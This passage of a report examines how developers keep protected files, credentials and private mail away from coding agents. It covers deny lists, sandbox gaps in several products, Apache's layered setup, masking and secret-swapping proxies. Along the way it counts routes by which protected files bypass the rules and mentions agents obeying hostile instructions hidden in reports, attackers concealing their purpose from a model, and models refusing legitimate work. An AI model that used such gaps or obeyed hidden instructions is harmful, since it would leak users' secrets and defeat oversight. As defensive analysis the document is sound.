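### Why a path or a command is the wrong thing to check

Roy's rule is an example of purpose-based access control, in which permission depends on what the access is for. Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li, who worked on the idea for databases, listed three ways a system could learn the purpose:

1. It can ask whoever wants the data, which requires complete trust in the answer.
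2. It can register each program for a fixed purpose, which doesn't suit a program with several uses.
3. It can try to infer the purpose, which is hard to do accurately.

Roy's written instructions, like the first method, depend on trusting the agent. Exempting the compiler is the second method, and a compiler has several uses.

The agent starts the compiler itself, so both run under the same user account and open the same file at the same path. A rule on that path therefore can't stop the agent from reading the file without also breaking the build. Checking the command's text doesn't solve this, because the agent writes the command. The two reads differ in where the contents go. The compiler turns them into machine code on the same computer, while the agent's copy enters its context and is sent to the provider.

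Someone who controls the operating system has a stronger option in type enforcement, an idea from 1985 that Linux now offers. A table lists which programs may open which kinds of file, and the system refuses everything else. Roy assumed an ordinary user, who can't install such a table. Even an administrator's table would control only which programs open the file, not what the compiler passes back to the agent, and Roy knows of no mechanism that controls both.

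Roy then listed 15 routes by which a protected file could reach the agent's context, and worked out which mechanism would refuse each one.

| Refused by | Routes |
|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The container blocked none of the routes, because the protected files were inside the project folder that the agent needed. Using both of the harness's mechanisms is clearly better than using one but still leaves a third of the routes open.

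These counts describe the rules as written, and they come from one author's study of one deployment. Roy ran only two of the 15 routes, both on decoy files, and both were refused. He classified the other 13 from the rules, the vendor's documentation and his own reasoning, and nobody else checked the result. Each route also represents a class of similar ones, so 5 out of 15 is not the chance that an attack would succeed.

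The general conclusion, that a rule naming a path can't distinguish between the programs that read it, is much more reliable than the counts. It follows from how such rules work, so it holds for any product.

### What the rules cost to run

Roy's protection included a deny list, a set of rules that each forbid one command on one target. He kept revising the list for five weeks, but it protected the same two targets, a folder and a file.

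| Version | Rules | New command names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | – |
| First revision | 488 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 4 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 0 |

The fourth revision fixed a different kind of mistake, even though the shrinking number of new names had made the list look nearly complete. Fifteen commands had been forbidden on the folder but not on the file, and the harness provides no way to specify that two targets need the same protection. Roy now generates all the rules from one inventory, which fixes that problem. The list still permits anything he didn't think of, the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. It also has 586 rules, too many for anyone to check by reading them.

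Roy also searched his session records from the second week of June to the end of July 2026 and found 64 refused commands. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands on one line, and the harness refused the whole line although only one command broke a rule. One common refused line deleted an old build folder and then rebuilt the solver, so a rule aimed at the deletion also blocked the rebuild.

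Hardly any of this trouble came from protecting the formulas:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to work outside its permitted area | 28 |
| The command could destroy something | 26 |
| Roy was testing a boundary on purpose | 5 |
| The command touched a protected target | 4 |
| Other | 1 |

None of the refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files. The count of four may be too low, because Roy put a refusal in that category only if no other category fitted, and his search couldn't find refusals by the agent's built-in file tools. A project whose protected files change every day would probably have many more.

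The refusal rate can't be calculated without the total number of commands. Handling the 64 refusals doesn't seem to have taken much time, though. If each had taken two minutes, the total would be about two hours in seven weeks. Maintaining the list may well have taken longer, but Roy reports no times for either task.

### A broker between the agent and the files

An ordinary user can get closer to Roy's rule with a trusted broker, a separate account that does the building:

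1. The user moves the protected files to a second account, which the agent can't reach.
2. The agent asks for a build and names the version of its own code to use, and nothing else.
3. The second account builds the solver with a recipe that the agent can't edit.
4. A filter removes protected material from the result and sends the rest to the agent.

This resembles Parnas's information hiding, since the agent works through a narrow interface and never sees what is behind it. The filter is hard to design. If it returns only "passed" or "failed", the agent doesn't know what to correct, and the loop of editing, building and fixing stops working, but the error message may quote the protected line.

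Error information was the most valuable category in *Asking What Matters*, but in Roy's case it can contain the secret.

Maintaining the build recipe also takes human time. Roy thinks a broker is the right choice if the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. If the group is still developing those files, a broker takes away the loop that made the agent useful. In the billing example, a broker could easily hold the clients' fees, which seldom change, but it would be a poor place for the currency function that contains the bug.

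### Which agent functions honour an exclusion

Several vendors let an organisation list files that the agent should not use. These lists have gaps much like Roy's, because an agent can reach a file through its built-in file tools, a shell command, or an added tool. Added tools often run as MCP servers, which are separate programs that follow a common standard for connecting tools to models.

| Product | Where exclusions apply | Where they don't |
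|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | File tools, through permission rules; shell commands, through the sandbox | MCP servers and the user's own automatic scripts run outside the sandbox |
| Cursor | Built-in file tools; sandboxed terminal commands in projects that use Git | Other terminal commands; MCP tools |
| GitHub Copilot app and command-line tool | Since September 2026, excluded files don't become context | – |
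| GitHub Copilot in code editors | Suggestions and ordinary chat | Edit and Agent modes, as of August 2026 |

The GitHub entries have changed recently. Roy, who consulted the documentation in October, quotes a statement that the command-line tool doesn't support exclusions. GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* contains that statement, but GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced support in the app and the command-line tool on 2 September for business and enterprise customers. The announcement doesn't cover Agent mode in editors.

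According to GitHub, even when a file is excluded from Copilot, the editor may still pass on information about it indirectly, such as the definition shown when a developer hovers over a function's name. An organisation that hides `fee(client)` might therefore still disclose the type of value it returns.

Cursor's *Ignore files* warns that terminal commands and MCP tools may still be able to read ignored files. But in 2026, a Cursor staff member explained on the company's forum, in *Documentation feedback*, that the sandbox does stop terminal commands run inside it from reading those files. Another confirmed, in *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, that it does so only if the project uses Git. Without Git to mark where the project ends, the sandbox might have to search a developer's entire home folder for files to block.

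The user who noticed this accepted the reason but objected that nothing warned him. He wanted the sandbox not to start if it couldn't enforce the list. Claude Code has a similar default. According to Anthropic, its sandbox is off by default, and if it can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless an administrator has changed the setting. The sandbox also lets commands read most of the computer by default, including credential files. Because these defaults don't disrupt developers' work, they are popular, and the missing protection is easy to overlook.

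Enforcement may also slow the agent down. The same Cursor user, whose repositories hold tens of thousands of files, sometimes waited several minutes for a trivial command to start in the sandbox. He first blamed a broad pattern in his exclusion list, but when he tested an artificial project with several hundred thousand empty files, he waited between 15 seconds and almost a minute and found no clear connection with the patterns. Cursor's staff couldn't reproduce the slowdown he described, so its cause is unknown.

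### Apache's embargoed security reports

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, receives reports of security flaws that have to stay secret until a fix is ready. Potiuk (2026), in *RFC-AI-0002*, describes a setup for using coding agents on this material, which Apache provides with its Magpie software. It has four layers:

1. A script starts the agent without the passwords and keys that the developer's shell would normally pass on.
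2. The sandbox keeps shell commands out of the developer's home folder, apart from a short list of exceptions.
3. Permission rules keep the agent's own file tools away from credentials.
4. The harness asks the developer to confirm actions that other people would see, such as publishing code or posting a comment.

The second and third layers are meant to enforce a rule very close to Roy's. GitHub's command-line tool may read the login token it needs, but the agent's file tool may not open the same file. However, the sandbox's exception applies to a path, so by Roy's argument it can't let GitHub's tool read the file and still block every other command the agent runs.

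The embargoed reports are in the project folder, so the agent reads them and the provider receives them. The setup protects the developer's credentials and other files from an agent that reads too widely or follows a hostile instruction hidden in a report. Potiuk warns that none of the layers protects a secret someone has left in the project folder.

Confirmation prompts became a burden at Apache. An early rule required approval whenever the agent used GitHub's tool, even to read an issue. A sweep across 30 trackers could produce a hundred prompts, too many to read carefully. Apache therefore split the agent's common operations between a read-only program that runs without approval and a program that can make changes and needs approval every time. The remaining prompts are probably more effective because the developer sees fewer of them.

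Some jobs also fail until the developer adapts them. For example, if a job relied on a password from the shell, the developer has to pass that password in for the session. Potiuk rejected running the agent in a virtual machine as the baseline because, although it would isolate the agent better, it would interfere with interactive work. He also chose not to block every attempt to leave the sandbox, since developers with a legitimate reason would learn to switch the protection off.

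An optional hardware key adds another layer of protection by signing code only after someone touches it. An agent that follows a hostile instruction can then prepare a change in the developer's name but can't normally sign it. By default, one touch allows signing for 15 seconds so that a developer can sign several changes together, but the agent could sign something else in that time.

The setup is good evidence that a large organisation considers this much work worthwhile. But Potiuk reports no counts of leaks, refusals or lost time, so it provides no figures for the break-even rule.

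### Bystanders in private mail

Apache uses masking for mail from people who report security flaws. The reporter may name others, such as a colleague or a victim, who never chose to be part of the conversation. Under Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0003* (2026), a local program replaces such a person's name with a code like N-a3f9d2, and also masks email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. It restores the real details just before the team sends a reply that needs them. The reporter's name stays visible because the team has to answer and give credit, and the names of the project's publicly listed collaborators stay visible too.

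Mail between a project's managers is treated differently because the whole message is private. The software refuses to fetch it unless every model in use is on an approved list. Claude Code and models on the user's own machine are approved by default. Most others need a link to a data-handling contract and the name of the person who approved them. Apache Magpie's *Privacy-LLM setup* explains that this prevents someone from adding a model for convenience and accidentally changing who can read the mail. The foundation's legal and privacy officers have not yet ratified the list.

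The masking is weaker than it looks, partly because the agent fetches the mail before masking it. A harness normally adds a tool's output to the context as soon as the tool finishes, so the first model has probably received the real names by the time the agent picks out the details to hide and calls the masking program. The masking can still keep them from models that handle the text later. Apache Magpie would prefer to mask the mail between the tool and the model, but Claude Code had no way to do this when the document was written.

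The program also hides only what the agent lists. MaskSQL's local model had a similar job and missed about two-fifths of the sensitive words. Apache's 48 automated tests check that the program replaces a listed name but don't measure how often the agent fails to list one.

The codes are easier to re-identify than a symbol like CLIENT_1, because the program computes each one from the name with a public formula. This lets two colleagues get the same code without sharing a list, but a provider could also put likely names through the formula and look for a match. There are about 16.8 million possible codes, so a list of 10,000 security researchers would produce a false match for a given code less than 0.1% of the time. Adding a secret key, shared within the team, to the formula would prevent this guessing and still give colleagues the same codes.

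### Credentials that code can use but the model can't see

Credentials are the easiest thing to withhold, because a model almost never needs the password itself. It only has to identify the service, and ordinary code can supply the password. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* gives the example of an assistant that sends notifications to phones. In the bad version, the developer puts the service's key in the model's instructions, and the model includes it in each request. In the corrected version, the model chooses the recipient and the message, and the code that sends the notification looks up the key. Auth0 sells login software, but its advice here is sound.

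The example also shows that exclusion lists, which stop the agent from opening a credential file, don't help if the organisation's own software copies the key from that file into the prompt.

A coding agent is harder to protect this way because it runs many programs that look for a key on the machine. Claude Code and Docker, a company whose software runs programs in isolated environments, can both give programs in the sandbox a placeholder key. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request goes to the right service. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes this for the key that an agent uses to reach its model provider.

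In Claude Code, the proxy has to decrypt outgoing traffic to make the swap. If someone forgets to set this up, the service receives the placeholder and rejects the login, so the mistake is obvious and nothing leaks. A mistake is harder to notice in the pattern an administrator can give to mark which part of a file is secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux issues a warning by default and leaves the whole file readable. Anthropic recommends blocking the file completely if the pattern might miss the secret.

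This arrangement probably has little effect on code quality, since the program still logs in and the model still gets the result. But Kenney and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't stop the agent from misusing the key's permissions.

Products for personal data follow a similar pattern but depend on software to detect what to hide. Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, advises masking names and addresses before sending text to a model. It suggests doing this with a small model that runs locally, such as OpenAI's downloadable Privacy Filter. A filter can miss a name, and models have guessed some masked details from the surrounding text, so Berkeley Lab is too confident when it considers the masked text safe to use with any model.

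### How often AI-assisted code leaks secrets

The best-known figures on actual leaks come from GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding them. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers commits, or saved sets of changes, in public GitHub repositories during 2025. GitGuardian found a secret in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The average rate for all AI-assisted code that year was also roughly double the rate for GitHub as a whole.

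The difference may have little to do with the agent. GitGuardian counted existing commits and did not assign similar tasks to people with and without an agent. People who use Claude Code may be less experienced, build more software that needs keys, or save more code in each commit. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers still decide what to publish. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in leaks looking common. The figures can't be applied directly to a company's private code, which outsiders don't normally see.

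Even so, the rates are high enough to matter. Suppose keeping keys away from the agent takes $1 of extra work per commit (an invented figure) and lowers the leak rate from 3.2% to 1.5%. By the break-even rule, this pays if an average leak costs more than about $59. Few companies would expect to replace a key and check for damage for less. If only a tenth of the difference came from the agent's access to keys, the threshold would be about $590, which is still low for a leaked key to a live payments database.

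GitGuardian reports that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 still work. Withholding keys from agents does not make those secrets safe, and replacing them may be a better use of time.

These counts are based on leaks, so they don't record what developers had tried to withhold. Roy's formulas, Apache's credentials and the Cursor user's configuration files are examples from people who chose to write about the problem. We can't tell from them how many developers hide nothing, or how many hide files and later give up because the agent keeps failing. A useful survey would have to ask a random sample of developers about both and compare their answers with their actual settings.

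### When the purpose is hidden too

All of these products hide files or values. An organisation may also want to hide what the work is for. PriCon did this by rewriting a hospital's supply problem as one about computing jobs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign while hiding the purpose of the work from it.

An honest company with a secret product and an attacker with a secret target can therefore look alike to the model and its provider. Much programming work is harmless or harmful depending on its purpose. A program that scans a network for weaknesses, for example, is useful to both the network's owner and an intruder. If the request doesn't reveal whose network it is, the model loses one of its main reasons to refuse.

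Hiding the purpose may lower the probability of a leak but raise the probability of misuse, for instance by an employee or by a thief using the company's account. If the probability of misuse rises by more than the probability of a leak falls, p₁ is higher than p₀ in the break-even rule, and withholding does harm even if it costs nothing. Withholding may also lower the success rate, because a cautious model that can't tell what a task is for may refuse legitimate work. Some of the harm also falls on strangers, whom a company may leave out when it estimates H.

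An abstract description can restore some of the context the model needs. A bank could say that it has authorised a test of its own payment system without naming itself or the product, and the model could then do the job within the stated limits. But an attacker can write the same sentence, and the model can't check whether it's true. The provider would have to confirm the customer's identity and authority separately, or look for suspicious patterns across many sessions. Looking for patterns requires keeping some of the records that a secretive customer would want deleted.
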